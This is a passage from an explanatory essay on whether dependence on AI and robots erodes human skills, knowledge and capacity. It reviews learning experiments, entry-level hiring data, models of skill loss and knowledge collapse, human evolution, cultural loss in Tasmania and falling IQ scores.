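| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Later in the same 90-minute session | Same as with a textbook |
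| Shen and Tamkin | Whatever the programmer asked for | Straight after the task | Worse than without AI |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Example replies | Outages, over several months | Faster than before the AI |
| Kestin and colleagues | Guided lessons | Straight after the lesson | Better than a class |

The results are consistent with each other if people learn mainly from the steps they carry out themselves. A full answer removes all the steps, while a hint removes only one. Feedback comes after the learner has finished, as when Go players check their moves against a program after a game. An example can teach someone who studies it and then produces something similar, but someone who only copies it learns little.

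This may be why copying seems to have helped the support workers but not the students. A worker who sent a suggested reply saw how the customer reacted, and then had to handle many similar chats without suggestions. A student could copy the last line of a solution without reading the reasoning above it. This explanation fits the results, but no study in the table compared answers, hints, examples and feedback on the same task.

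Trying a problem before getting help probably also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kumar and others, in which people learned more if they attempted maths problems before seeing an AI's response. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more, and those who had asked the AI did worse once they could no longer use it.

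Wu and colleagues also varied how much people had to give up to get help, and people asked more often when they had to give up less. A tool could therefore, for instance, give a hint at once and the full answer only after a short wait, instead of answering every question immediately or refusing. Some learners would still wait for the answer, but fewer would ask for it out of habit.

The puzzle experiment also found that people's scores with the AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A school that graded only practice would likewise overestimate students who practiced with AI. It would have ranked the Turkish students who used GPT Tutor far above those who used textbooks, with GPT Base users in between.

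Withholding answers does not always help people, though. A programmer who needs Trio for a single afternoon has no reason to learn it and may reasonably want working code. AI developers have begun to write rules about when a system should teach instead of answering, and these rules have to distinguish this programmer from a student preparing for an exam.

### Years of use

An early loss could shrink with time. Shen and Tamkin measured learning over less than an hour, and a programmer who went on to use Trio at work might catch up in a day or two.

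The gap could also grow if later lessons depend on earlier ones. Suppose a student learns 17 percent less of every topic than her classmates. If the topics are unrelated, she will stay 17 percent behind. If each topic depends completely on the one before, by the fourth she will know only about 47 percent of what they know (0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83). School maths is between these extremes, and the Turkish experiment was too short to show where.

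*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, especially for periods longer than those studied.

The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming and can use AI without anyone stopping them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025 and looks for a pattern in their practice that suggests heavy AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests.

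The study suggests that the elite programmers used AI to add to their practice, while many others used it as a substitute. If so, contests that forbid AI would select the people who had really learned. But these users chose how to practise. People who were losing interest in programming might have turned to AI because they no longer wanted to improve, in which case AI didn't cause their slower progress.

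Beginners also learn a job from other people. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) is based on interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said that learning with AI was faster but shallower. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask how to write a piece of code or which library to choose, because the AI answered those questions. They still went to senior colleagues about business rules and overall system design.

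A beginner who asks a colleague a simple question may get an answer to something she hadn't thought to ask, and the colleague finds out what she doesn't understand. If she asks an AI instead, it may explain the code just as well, but her colleague won't learn where she needs help. One developer said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well." The interviews can't show whether that is true. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who had used AI since their first day in the job and test them without it several years later.

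## Can individual dependence turn into a lasting loss for society?

Individual dependence can turn into a lasting loss for society if everyone stops practising the same skill, nobody trains replacements and people have no reason to start again. Several mathematical models show how sensible choices could lead to such a loss, but nobody has observed the sudden, irreversible collapse that occurs in some of them. The most worrying evidence so far is that American firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but it is unclear how much of this decline is due to AI.

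### Depending on people and depending on machines

Nearly everyone depends on skills they don't have. A surgeon who can't mend her boiler calls a plumber, and the plumber relies on her if he needs his appendix out. Specialisation like this makes both more productive. Society loses no skills this way, because every task that one person hands over gives someone else practice.

If the surgeon has a robot mend the boiler, no person gets the practice. That hardly matters while other households still call plumbers. But if every household buys a robot, plumbers lose their customers and then their apprentices, and a generation later there may be nobody who can mend a boiler or tell whether the robot has done it properly. This can happen even though each household made a reasonable choice, since it saved some money and had a negligible effect on the number of plumbers.

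Economists call this kind of side effect an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision. Two externalities matter most for step 4 of the argument about robots, in which the loss spreads to all of society and persists. Employers who train beginners don't receive the full benefit of doing so, and neither do people who add to shared knowledge.

### Who pays to train a beginner

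Suppose a law firm spends $30,000 of its senior lawyers' time training a beginner, and the training makes her later work worth an extra $50,000. The firm gets only $20,000 of that, because once she is skilled she can ask for higher pay or leave for a competitor. But while she is learning, she does routine research that earns the firm $15,000 more than it pays her. The firm gains $5,000 overall, so it trains her.

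Now suppose a machine takes over the routine research. Training her would cost the firm $10,000 more than it got back, so the firm stops, even though the training would still create $20,000 more than it cost. (All these figures are invented.)

The beginner would gain from the training, so in principle she could pay for it. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why she usually can't. Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, so she can't fully write it down and a beginner has to learn it by working beside her. A bank can't repossess this knowledge, so it won't accept it as security for a loan. A beginner with no savings can pay only with her labour, by accepting a lower wage. That wage can't fall below zero, and automation makes her labour less valuable.

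In Ide's model, people spend the first half of their working lives as novices and the second half as experts, and each novice ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. The best experts take on several novices each, so their methods spread. When machines do more of the routine work, those experts need fewer novices, and some beginners go to work for weaker experts instead. Output rises immediately, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would have been. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall.

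Automation could instead spread knowledge faster, if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to run larger operations and take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic version better, but he says direct evidence on where displaced beginners go is scarce. In the basic model, a beginner also cannot overtake her mentor or learn from a book or an AI tutor.

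### Entry-level jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could affect, then compared employment in each fifth with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
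|---|---|
| Everyone | up about 6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | up about 4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | up about 10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | down about 11% |

The researchers summarise the last two rows as a 19 percent gap. Young people's employment fell to 89 percent of its earlier level in the exposed jobs and rose to 110 percent in the others, and 89 is about 19 percent less than 110. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from people leaving or losing jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

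Some of the evidence points to AI as a cause of the gap. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and the falls are concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, not to help them do it. But the exposed occupations were already following a somewhat different path before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after accounting for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the gap as a description of what has happened, not an estimate of AI's effect.

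Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the exposed jobs are office jobs that people can do from home, where a beginner can't watch colleagues work. A firm whose senior staff are rarely in the office might prefer to hire people who already know the job, with or without AI. The researchers still found the gap after controlling for remote work. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because their measures describe whole occupations and can't show whether the senior staff at a particular firm were at home.

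The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the slowdown in hiring. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so it can't explain a slowdown that began much earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also note that studies using other data and methods have reached different results.

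Even if AI caused the whole gap, society would lose skills slowly. If a profession with 40-year careers hired 19 percent fewer beginners for ten years, it would end up with only about 5 percent fewer members. The loss would be more serious if hiring kept falling, or if the beginners who did find jobs were learning from weaker mentors, as in Ide's model. Job counts don't measure the quality of mentoring.

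### Knowledge that everyone shares

When a programmer tracks down a rare fault, she repairs her own system and learns something that would help other programmers. Her employer pays her for the repair but not for the benefit to others. If an AI suggests the repair, she has no need to investigate, and other programmers never hear what she would have found. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build a model around this externality in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

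In their model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn about their own case also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. The AI gives good advice about particular cases, so people make less effort. General knowledge meanwhile goes out of date as the world changes. If X is how accurate it is now, then its accuracy in the next period is given by

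1/X(next) = 1/(X + N) + C

where N is the new knowledge that comes from everyone's effort and C is how much the world changes.

For example, if X and N are both 4 and C is 0.125, then 1/X(next) is 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25. X stays at 4 because people learn just fast enough to keep up. If AI advice halves their effort, N falls to 2 and X drops to about 3.4. People with less general knowledge also get less out of studying their own case, so the next generation makes even less effort. In the worst case, the decline continues until no general knowledge is left. The AI's advice is then worthless too, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that nobody can use it without some general knowledge.

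This collapse can happen only if effort is extremely responsive to rewards. In the model, when effort is already low, a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning has to reduce effort by more than 4 percent. Nobody has measured this response. Working hours generally respond far less to changes in pay, although people may give up learning more readily than working.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a reply to the model, also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins, and in one extension of the model they let the AI generate general knowledge. Society then keeps some general knowledge even in the worst outcome. Another critic, Robbins, argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's results would change if it included overlapping generations and people with different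 preferences. Everyone in the model is identical, so there are no enthusiasts who would keep studying a subject for its own sake and no grandparents to teach it.

The data cover only the beginning of the process. Programmers now post and answer fewer questions on the website Stack Overflow, and the reply cites a 25 percent fall in the knowledge they share publicly there. We would expect this if people were asking an AI instead. But many of the missing questions may already have been answered, in which case little knowledge has been lost.

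In the model, people can be better off in the long run with a less accurate AI, because very accurate advice discourages learning. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers and then permanently cap their accuracy. It is hard to imagine a government ordering a medical AI to give worse advice. Making it easier for people to share what they learn is less drastic and, in the model, always leaves them better off.

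### A skill that doesn't come back

A simpler model shows how a loss could outlast its cause. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let s be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and let u be the share of tasks that she does without help. In each period her skill changes by

a·u·(1 − s) − d·(1 − u)·s

The first part is learning, which increases with practice and slows as she approaches mastery. The second is forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she hands to the machine. Suppose a is 0.2 and d is 0.05. Her skill then settles at the level where learning and forgetting balance.

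| Share of tasks done unaided | Skill in the long run |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.17 |

So far the loss is reversible, because someone who goes back to doing half her tasks unaided will eventually return to 0.80. But people choose how much to practise based partly on how good the machine is. Suppose they do half their tasks themselves while they are better than the machine and only 5 percent once the machine is better.

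If the machine's skill is 0.6, a society can settle in either of two states. In one, people have a skill of 0.80 and keep practising because they are better than the machine, so their skill stays at 0.80. In the other, people have a skill of 0.17 and leave the work to the machine, so they never improve. If engineers raise the machine's skill to 0.9, even the skilled people are worse than it, so they stop practising and fall to 0.17.

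If the machine later falls back to 0.6, the people at 0.17 are still worse than it is, so they still have no reason to practise. They remain unskilled, even though people were skilled when the machine was at 0.6 before the improvement.

With these numbers, the skilled people take seven periods to fall below 0.6. If the machine gets worse within six periods, they are still better than it is and go back to practising. If it gets worse after seven, they don't. They could still learn, but their incentives keep them from practising. If a rule made everyone do half their tasks unaided, they would pass 0.6 in nine periods and would then choose to practise without the rule.

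The trap also depends on everyone switching at the same point. Some people would practise for fun, some would distrust the machine, and some would be much better than average, so skill would probably decline more gradually. One person who follows the rule does society no harm, but the collective loss arises because the same machine gives everyone a reason to stop practising at about the same time.

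### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a more elaborate model of the same kind. Their equation for human capability, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is higher than their own, and when others around them are delegating. The main difference from the simpler model is the factor (H + ε), which makes people with little skill learn slowly. The constant ε is only 0.01, so someone who starts with no skill at all barely learns at first.

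The researchers simulated 100 people for 200 steps at each level of AI capability, K. Human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. It fell most steeply near a K of 0.85, which the researchers call the critical threshold. Under different settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92. However, the simulated people started with a capability of about 0.8, so the threshold may largely reflect the point at which AI capability exceeds theirs. Without random variation, a society that started fully skilled and delegated nothing would keep its skills at any K below 1.

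The data behind the model are thin. The researchers chose each of the four forgetting rates to match a single published result, so the fit doesn't test the model. Some of those results don't measure forgetting. For example, the researchers treat the 17 percent gap between the Turkish students who used an ordinary chatbot and those who used textbooks as a decline that built up over four sessions. They also treat the roughly 21 percent fall in the Polish colonoscopy study as lost skill, although it may have had other causes.

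Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Scores fell more steeply in countries where more people used the internet. The fit is close, but internet use is a poor measure of how much work people delegate to AI, and schools changed in many other ways over the same period. The researchers accept that this comparison can't establish cause. They also say existing evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they regard as a hypothesis.

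To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four exams and benchmarks by human experts' scores. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. They treat these figures as upper bounds on K, since a system that passes a bar exam may still be unable to do a lawyer's job. If the figures were a good measure of K, AI would have crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

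Their best-known recommendation is that people do 20 percent of tasks without AI, or about one day a week. They report that this preserves 92 percent more capability, a relative increase from 0.159 to 0.305 when K is 0.9. That is still less than half of what people started with and well below the 0.5 that the researchers treat as resilient. Reaching 0.5 requires doing about 40 percent of tasks without AI. In the simpler model, a 20 percent rule keeps skill at 0.50, so the benefit depends heavily on which invented equation one uses.

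Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it, but their own equation doesn't support this. They say that people who start from nothing and stop using AI would need about 2,000 time units to reach a capability of 0.5. Solving the equation with their settings gives about 92, because learning speeds up as soon as people regain a little skill. A sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper gives a recovery time of 78. In this model too, people stay dependent mainly because the AI is still there and still better than they are.

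### A model that allows for gains

Jolakoski and colleagues model two mental abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, which normally support each other. They don't build decline into their equations: AI can weaken or strengthen each ability and the support between them.

In one version, AI erodes reasoning by an amount n but makes reasoning more useful for building knowledge by an amount p. If p is smaller than n, both reasoning and knowledge fall. If p is between n and about 1.9 times n, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. If p is larger than that, both rise, because the extra knowledge helps people reason.

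The researchers chose the values of n and p rather than estimating them from data, so the model can't show which outcome to expect. They call irreversible decline an open empirical question.

### Enfeeblement

Enfeeblement is a society's loss of the ability to run its own affairs because machines run them. A society can lose the necessary skills, as in Forster's story, where nobody can repair the Machine. It can also lose influence, as in "The Evitable Conflict," where the officials are mostly competent but the Machines decide where the economy is going.

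In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people losing influence. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do most of what these people do, institutions will have less reason to respond to people's needs. This can happen without any AI rebelling if each organisation replaces people where that is cheaper, and any that refuses may lose out to competitors.

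The effects could also reinforce each other. If a government gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it needs ordinary taxpayers' goodwill less. Those companies can then press for laws that help them replace more people, which makes the government rely on them even more. Voters could in principle stop this, but they may get their news and advice from the same companies' systems.

This argument could apply even if people stayed skilled and energetic, because nobody might need their work. It gives no date, and it depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, including as officials and soldiers, and on governments failing to respond. People who don't work can still vote, and pensioners are a partial counterexample to the argument. They have a great deal of political influence in many countries although hardly any employer needs them, but those countries'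 economies still depend on other people's work.

### Keeping skills on purpose

Institutions can decide to preserve a skill that individuals would give up. Most of the models leave this out because they include only individuals making their own choices. In the simpler model, if 2 percent of people had to do half their tasks unaided, their skill would stay at 0.80 whatever everyone else did. Society would still have people who could check the machines, run things in an emergency and teach the others.

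Some institutions already try to preserve skills that technology has made less necessary. As Park and colleagues point out, American aviation regulators recommend that airline pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars when satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. An institution can therefore revive a skill after years of neglect, at least when books and a few experts survive.

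But someone has to pay for people to practice without AI. In a simulation reported in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026), a person and an AI working together did no better than the better of the two working alone, even when the person lost no skill. The pair did better only when the simulation included an added way for human skill to improve the final result. If real workplaces are similar, an employer that pays for unaided practice may get nothing back until the AI fails. A navy can justify that cost as insurance, but a firm with cheaper competitors will find it harder.

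It is also hard to know whether the insurance works. Di Santi and Florida recommend regularly testing people with the AI switched off. A hospital that did this would find out which skills its staff were losing, while someone could still teach those skills.

An institution also has to decide how many experts to keep. Two percent of a large profession may be plenty, but in a small one it might be only a handful of people, who could all retire in the same decade. Small populations sometimes lose techniques that only a few members know. The experts would also need time to teach everyone else, and while a city could wait for more plumbers, it couldn't wait for people to run its water supply.

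## Could machines slow or reverse human evolution?

Machines could change human evolution, but they couldn't reverse it, because biological evolution has no set direction. Any genetic effect of robots would depend on who has children, and would probably take centuries to become noticeable. Knowledge that people pass on by teaching can disappear much faster, so step 5 of the argument is stronger as a claim about culture than about genes.

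### What comfort can change

Natural selection favours the gene variants whose carriers leave the most surviving children in their environment. This can lead a species to lose an ability. Some fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and they are as well adapted to the cave as their sighted relatives are to a river. People who see this loss as a step backwards are judging the value of eyes rather than how well the fish are adapted.

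In the dark, mutations that damaged a fish's eyes no longer made it less likely to survive or breed, so those mutations could spread by chance. Fish that used no energy growing eyes may also have had an advantage. A fish that used its eyes less did not pass on weaker eyes to its offspring. Likewise, people who become idle don't pass on that idleness through their genes, so comfort would have a genetic effect only if it changed who had children or how many they had.

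### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders use a simple equation to predict how fast selection will change a trait such as milk yield:

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the parents' average for the trait minus the whole population's average, with each parent counted once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. R is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next.

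Suppose that, in a world of helpful robots, people with low scores on some mental ability had slightly more children than people with high scores. The average parent might then score 0.05 standard deviations below the population average. If the ability's heritability were 0.4, the next generation's average would fall by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations. On an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, this is 0.3 points.

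Ten generations of the same selection would lower the average by 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points. At 28 years per generation, that would take about 280 years. These figures are invented, but the timescale doesn't depend much on the details. Even if selection were twice as strong, the same fall would take 140 years.

Skills can fade far sooner. Some of the dosimetrists who relied on a planning program said they had become slower at planning by hand within nine months, about a fortieth of a generation. The equation also assumes that the environment stays the same. If schools got slightly better or worse in the meantime, the effect on test scores could easily be larger than the effect of selection.

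### Mutation, drift and weaker selection

Biologists speak of relaxed selection when a trait matters less than it used to for survival and reproduction. Poor eyesight was a serious handicap for a hunter, but it hardly affects how many children an office worker with glasses will have. Once selection relaxes, mutation and genetic drift have more influence on the genes involved. Mutation produces new variants in every generation, and drift makes variants more or less common by chance.

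Drift is much stronger in small populations. If a variant makes up half the copies of a gene in a population of 20,000, about the size of Solaria's, chance alone typically changes its share by about a quarter of a percentage point in one generation. In a population of eight billion, the typical change is about 600 times smaller.

In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), Lynch argued that modern life is relaxing selection against many slightly harmful mutations, and that people's physical and mental condition will slowly deteriorate as a result. A harmful variant normally stays rare because selection removes it about as fast as mutation produces it. Its share of all copies of the gene settles near u/s, where u is the rate at which mutation produces it and s is the disadvantage to carriers.

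For example, suppose one gene copy in 100,000 mutates each generation and carriers of the mutation have 1 percent fewer surviving children. The mutation will settle at a frequency of 0.00001/0.01, or one copy in 1,000. If medicine removes nine tenths of the disadvantage, the mutation will eventually become ten times as common. But by Lynch's formula, half of that increase would take about 700 generations, or nearly 20,000 years.

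The total effect could appear sooner, because many genes would be changing at once. According to Lynch, an average newborn has about 100 new mutations. If one of those 100 is harmful and reduces fitness (the number of surviving offspring a person can expect) by about 1 percent, then fitness falls by about 1 percent per generation. Lynch thinks the figure could be as high as 5 percent. He expects technologically advanced societies to see notable changes within about a century.

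Lynch also suggests that living in societies may relax selection on mental abilities, because people can divide demanding tasks among themselves. Robots that took over those tasks would relax it further. But he adds that complex societies may favour new ways of processing information, so social living could either weaken or strengthen selection on mental abilities.

### Why the 1 percent estimate is uncertain

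Lynch acknowledges that his estimate is indirect and compares it with an experiment on mice. Researchers bred a strain with about 6.7 times the human mutation rate, and the number of offspring per mating fell by 3.35 percent a generation. Dividing by 6.7 gives about 0.5 percent for humans, which is at least in the same range as Lynch's estimate. However, the mice declined because of extra mutations and inbreeding, not because their lives were too comfortable.

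The 1 percent figure also applies only if selection has stopped completely. Roth and Wakeley, in *Taking Exception to Human Eugenics*, give several reasons to doubt that it has. Between 30 and 40 percent of conceptions end in miscarriage, and genetic abnormalities account for at least half of these. Family size also still varies. Among American women in their early forties, the share without children rose from 10 percent in 1976 to 18 percent in 2008.

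There is some direct evidence that selection still removes harmful mutations. Children of older fathers tend to inherit more new mutations, and Arslan and colleagues (2017) found that these children were less likely to survive and reproduce in three historical Western populations and one from the twentieth century. Woodley of Menie, Sarraf and Fernandes (2018) reply in *Mutation accumulation is still potentially problematic, despite declining paternal age* that this selection may be too weak to stop mutations from accumulating.

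Roth and Wakeley also object that a mutation is harmful only in a particular environment. They quote the geneticist James Crow, who asked, "Who worries about having to wear spectacles?" A gene for short sight does little damage where people can get glasses. A 1 percent fall in fitness is also not the same as a 1 percent fall in running speed or intelligence, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

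Crow's question has a less reassuring answer in a world run by robots. People who depended on robots to correct thousands of small genetic defects would be in trouble if the robots failed. A lack of skills would cause trouble much sooner than the defects would, because nobody would have learned to grind lenses or make insulin.

Arguments about genetic decline have also done great harm. Roth and Wakeley point out that leading geneticists made similar claims in the 1920s and 1930s. Those claims led to eugenic policies, and people later used them to support Nazi programmes of genocide. Lynch does not recommend such policies, but his critics think anyone making the argument has a duty to discuss that history.

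Robots that obeyed the First Law would probably weaken natural selection a little further. Roth and Wakeley note that accidents were the most common cause of death among Americans aged 1 to 44, and the robots would prevent most of them. But nearly all children in rich countries already survive to adulthood, so robots couldn't weaken selection through differences in survival much more. They could have a larger effect on how many children people choose to have.

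### Education-linked genes in Iceland

Kong, Frigge and colleagues measured selection of this second kind in Iceland in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017). They gave each of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 a genetic score. The score adds up the small effects of many variants that tend to go with more years of schooling. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

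The fall happened mainly because people with high scores had their children later. A woman whose score was one standard deviation higher had her first child about seven months later and had 0.084 fewer children on average. Most of the difference in family size comes from very young parents. When children born to mothers aged 21 or younger and fathers aged 22 or younger were excluded, the score had no relationship with family size.

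Among women with the same amount of education, those with high scores still had fewer children, so time spent at university does not fully explain the difference. Kong and colleagues suggest that the score partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards.

The effect on intelligence would be small. A fall in the genetic score of 0.01 standard deviations per decade corresponds to about 0.04 IQ points per decade. But the score explains less than 4 percent of the variation in education. If the genes it misses explain much more and are changing in the same way, Kong and colleagues estimate that the fall could be 0.3 points per decade. Over 280 years, IQ would fall by roughly 1 point at the lower rate and 8 points at the higher one, so the size of the effect depends heavily on variants that nobody had measured.

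The trend may not last that long, because it depends on how a society arranges education, work and childcare. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* cites research from several countries where more schooling is associated with larger families for one sex and smaller families for the other. In a Wisconsin study, a genetic tendency towards education was linked to having fewer children only among men, whereas in Iceland the link was stronger among women.

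Robots could even weaken the trend. If a robot could handle a baby's night feeds, a long education would be less of a reason to delay having children. Nobody has tested this, and neither Lynch nor the Icelandic researchers measured any effect of robots or AI.

ZME Science quotes Kari Stefansson, who worked on the Icelandic study, as saying that education levels rose for decades despite this selection. Better access to schools and universities evidently mattered far more than the genetic change.

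### New technology can bring new selection

Farming was also a technology that changed how people worked and ate, and it didn't stop human evolution. *A Map of Recent Positive Selection in the Human Genome* describes strong recent selection for genetic variants that suited new ways of life. One such variant, which lets adults digest milk, spread after people began keeping dairy animals. Farmers also lived closer to each other and to their animals, so infectious diseases spread more easily and resistance to them became more valuable.

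In 2007 the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued that human genetic adaptation had sped up over the past 40,000 years. A larger population produces more new mutations, including the rare useful ones, and farming and city life gave people more to adapt to. The claim is hard to test because the methods used detect recent genetic changes more easily than old ones. McCoy and Akey (2017), in *Selection plays the hand it was dealt*, describe the role of adaptation in recent human evolution as still controversial.

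Comfort can also increase genetic variety. *Clinical consequences of human evolution shaped by cultural trends* (Greenspan, 2013) attributes growing genetic differences between people to population growth, weaker selection and possibly older fathers. Some of the new variants will contribute to disease. But selection can act only on variants that exist, so a more varied population also has more variants that could prove useful if conditions change.

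In *Smaller brains?*, the evolutionary biologist Brooks (2024) compares the spread of AI technologies with the spread of species through an ecosystem and asks how people might adapt to living with AI. Neuroscience News reports that he thinks traits such as brain size, attention span and personality could change.

Machines could affect human evolution by changing who has children and with whom. A dating app that introduced people who would never otherwise have met would change which genes are combined in their children. If some people preferred an artificial companion to a human partner and had no children, any gene variants that made this choice more likely would become less common. The population could then evolve to find artificial companions less attractive, a change that has nothing to do with laziness.

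Brooks makes no firm predictions. According to SciTechDaily, he concludes that AI's effects on human genes are likely to be small compared with its effects on people's lives and cultural evolution.

### How a culture gains and loses skills

People can build things that no one person could have invented, because each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out. A young boat builder copies an experienced one, and if she finds a better way to seal a joint, the next builders can copy her. But copying also introduces errors, and a skill can get worse if errors outpace improvements.

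Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this process. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilful person. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the teacher of the next generation. The average skill then changes by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where a is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, b is how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. The last term, ln N, is the natural logarithm of N. More learners mean a better chance that one of them will surpass the teacher. In the table, b is 1 and the values of a are invented.

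| Number of learners | Simple skill (a = 5) | Complex skill (a = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | falls by 0.5 | falls by 3.5 |
| 1,000 | rises by 2.5 | falls by 0.5 |
| 10,000 | rises by 4.8 | rises by 1.8 |

A group of 1,000 can therefore get better at simple skills while losing complex ones. The complex skills decline because too few people are learning them to make up for the errors in copying, even if nobody is lazy or stupid.

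In a world with robots, N would be the number of people who still learn a skill. If robots built nearly all the boats, a country of 50 million might have only 50 people learning to build them, and their craft could deteriorate as if they lived on a small island. The keepers of old skills described in the previous section might also be few enough to face this problem.

Books, videos and robot teachers would help people pass on skills by reducing copying errors. Machines can also add new ideas for people to copy, as Go programs did for professional players. The outcome would depend on whether people still wanted to learn from these sources.

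### Tasmania

Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they remained isolated until Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century.

By then the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. The bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks people may have used some of them to sew warm clothing, which also seems to have vanished. The Tasmanians did make small improvements to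 their basic stone tools, as the model predicts.

Researchers dispute both the facts and the explanation. Fish bones disappear from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and many archaeologists conclude that Tasmanians stopped fishing. But Henrich cites another researcher's suggestion that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals people butchered, in which case Tasmanians may not have fished before then either. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether they did.

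A larger objection is that population size may not be the reason tools disappeared. People might have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed what the tools produced. The model also depends on everyone being able to find and copy the most skilled person. If children mostly learn from their parents, the size of the wider population matters much less. Some researchers have concluded that demography explains little of the change archaeologists have found.

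The Tasmanians had no machines to do their work and had to find their own food every day. If Henrich is right, their history would be evidence that a society can lose skills even when its people have to work hard. It also suggests that the Spacers' small, scattered populations might have lost skills even without robots.

### Falling test scores

People who fear that humanity is already in decline often point to IQ tests. Average scores rose steadily in many countries for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. A meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite puts the rise at 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. That rise is ten times as fast as their larger estimate of genetic decline. More recently, scores have levelled off or fallen in several countries.

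Norway has unusually good data because for decades nearly all young men took the same kind of test before military service. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, examined the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991. The average score rose, then began to fall among men born after 1975.

To find out whether genes were responsible, they compared full brothers and found both the rise and the fall in scores between them. If scores had fallen because less able parents were having more children, the population would contain more men from low-scoring families, but younger brothers should still do about as well as their older brothers. Birth order can't easily explain the pattern either, because it would have to help younger brothers in one period and hold them back in the next.

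In a plain-language summary, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg add that low-ability men had fewer children than others. They conclude that any genetic effect was negligible over the period. The study doesn't identify which environmental changes lowered the scores, so schooling, reading habits, health and ways of spending free time all remain possible causes.

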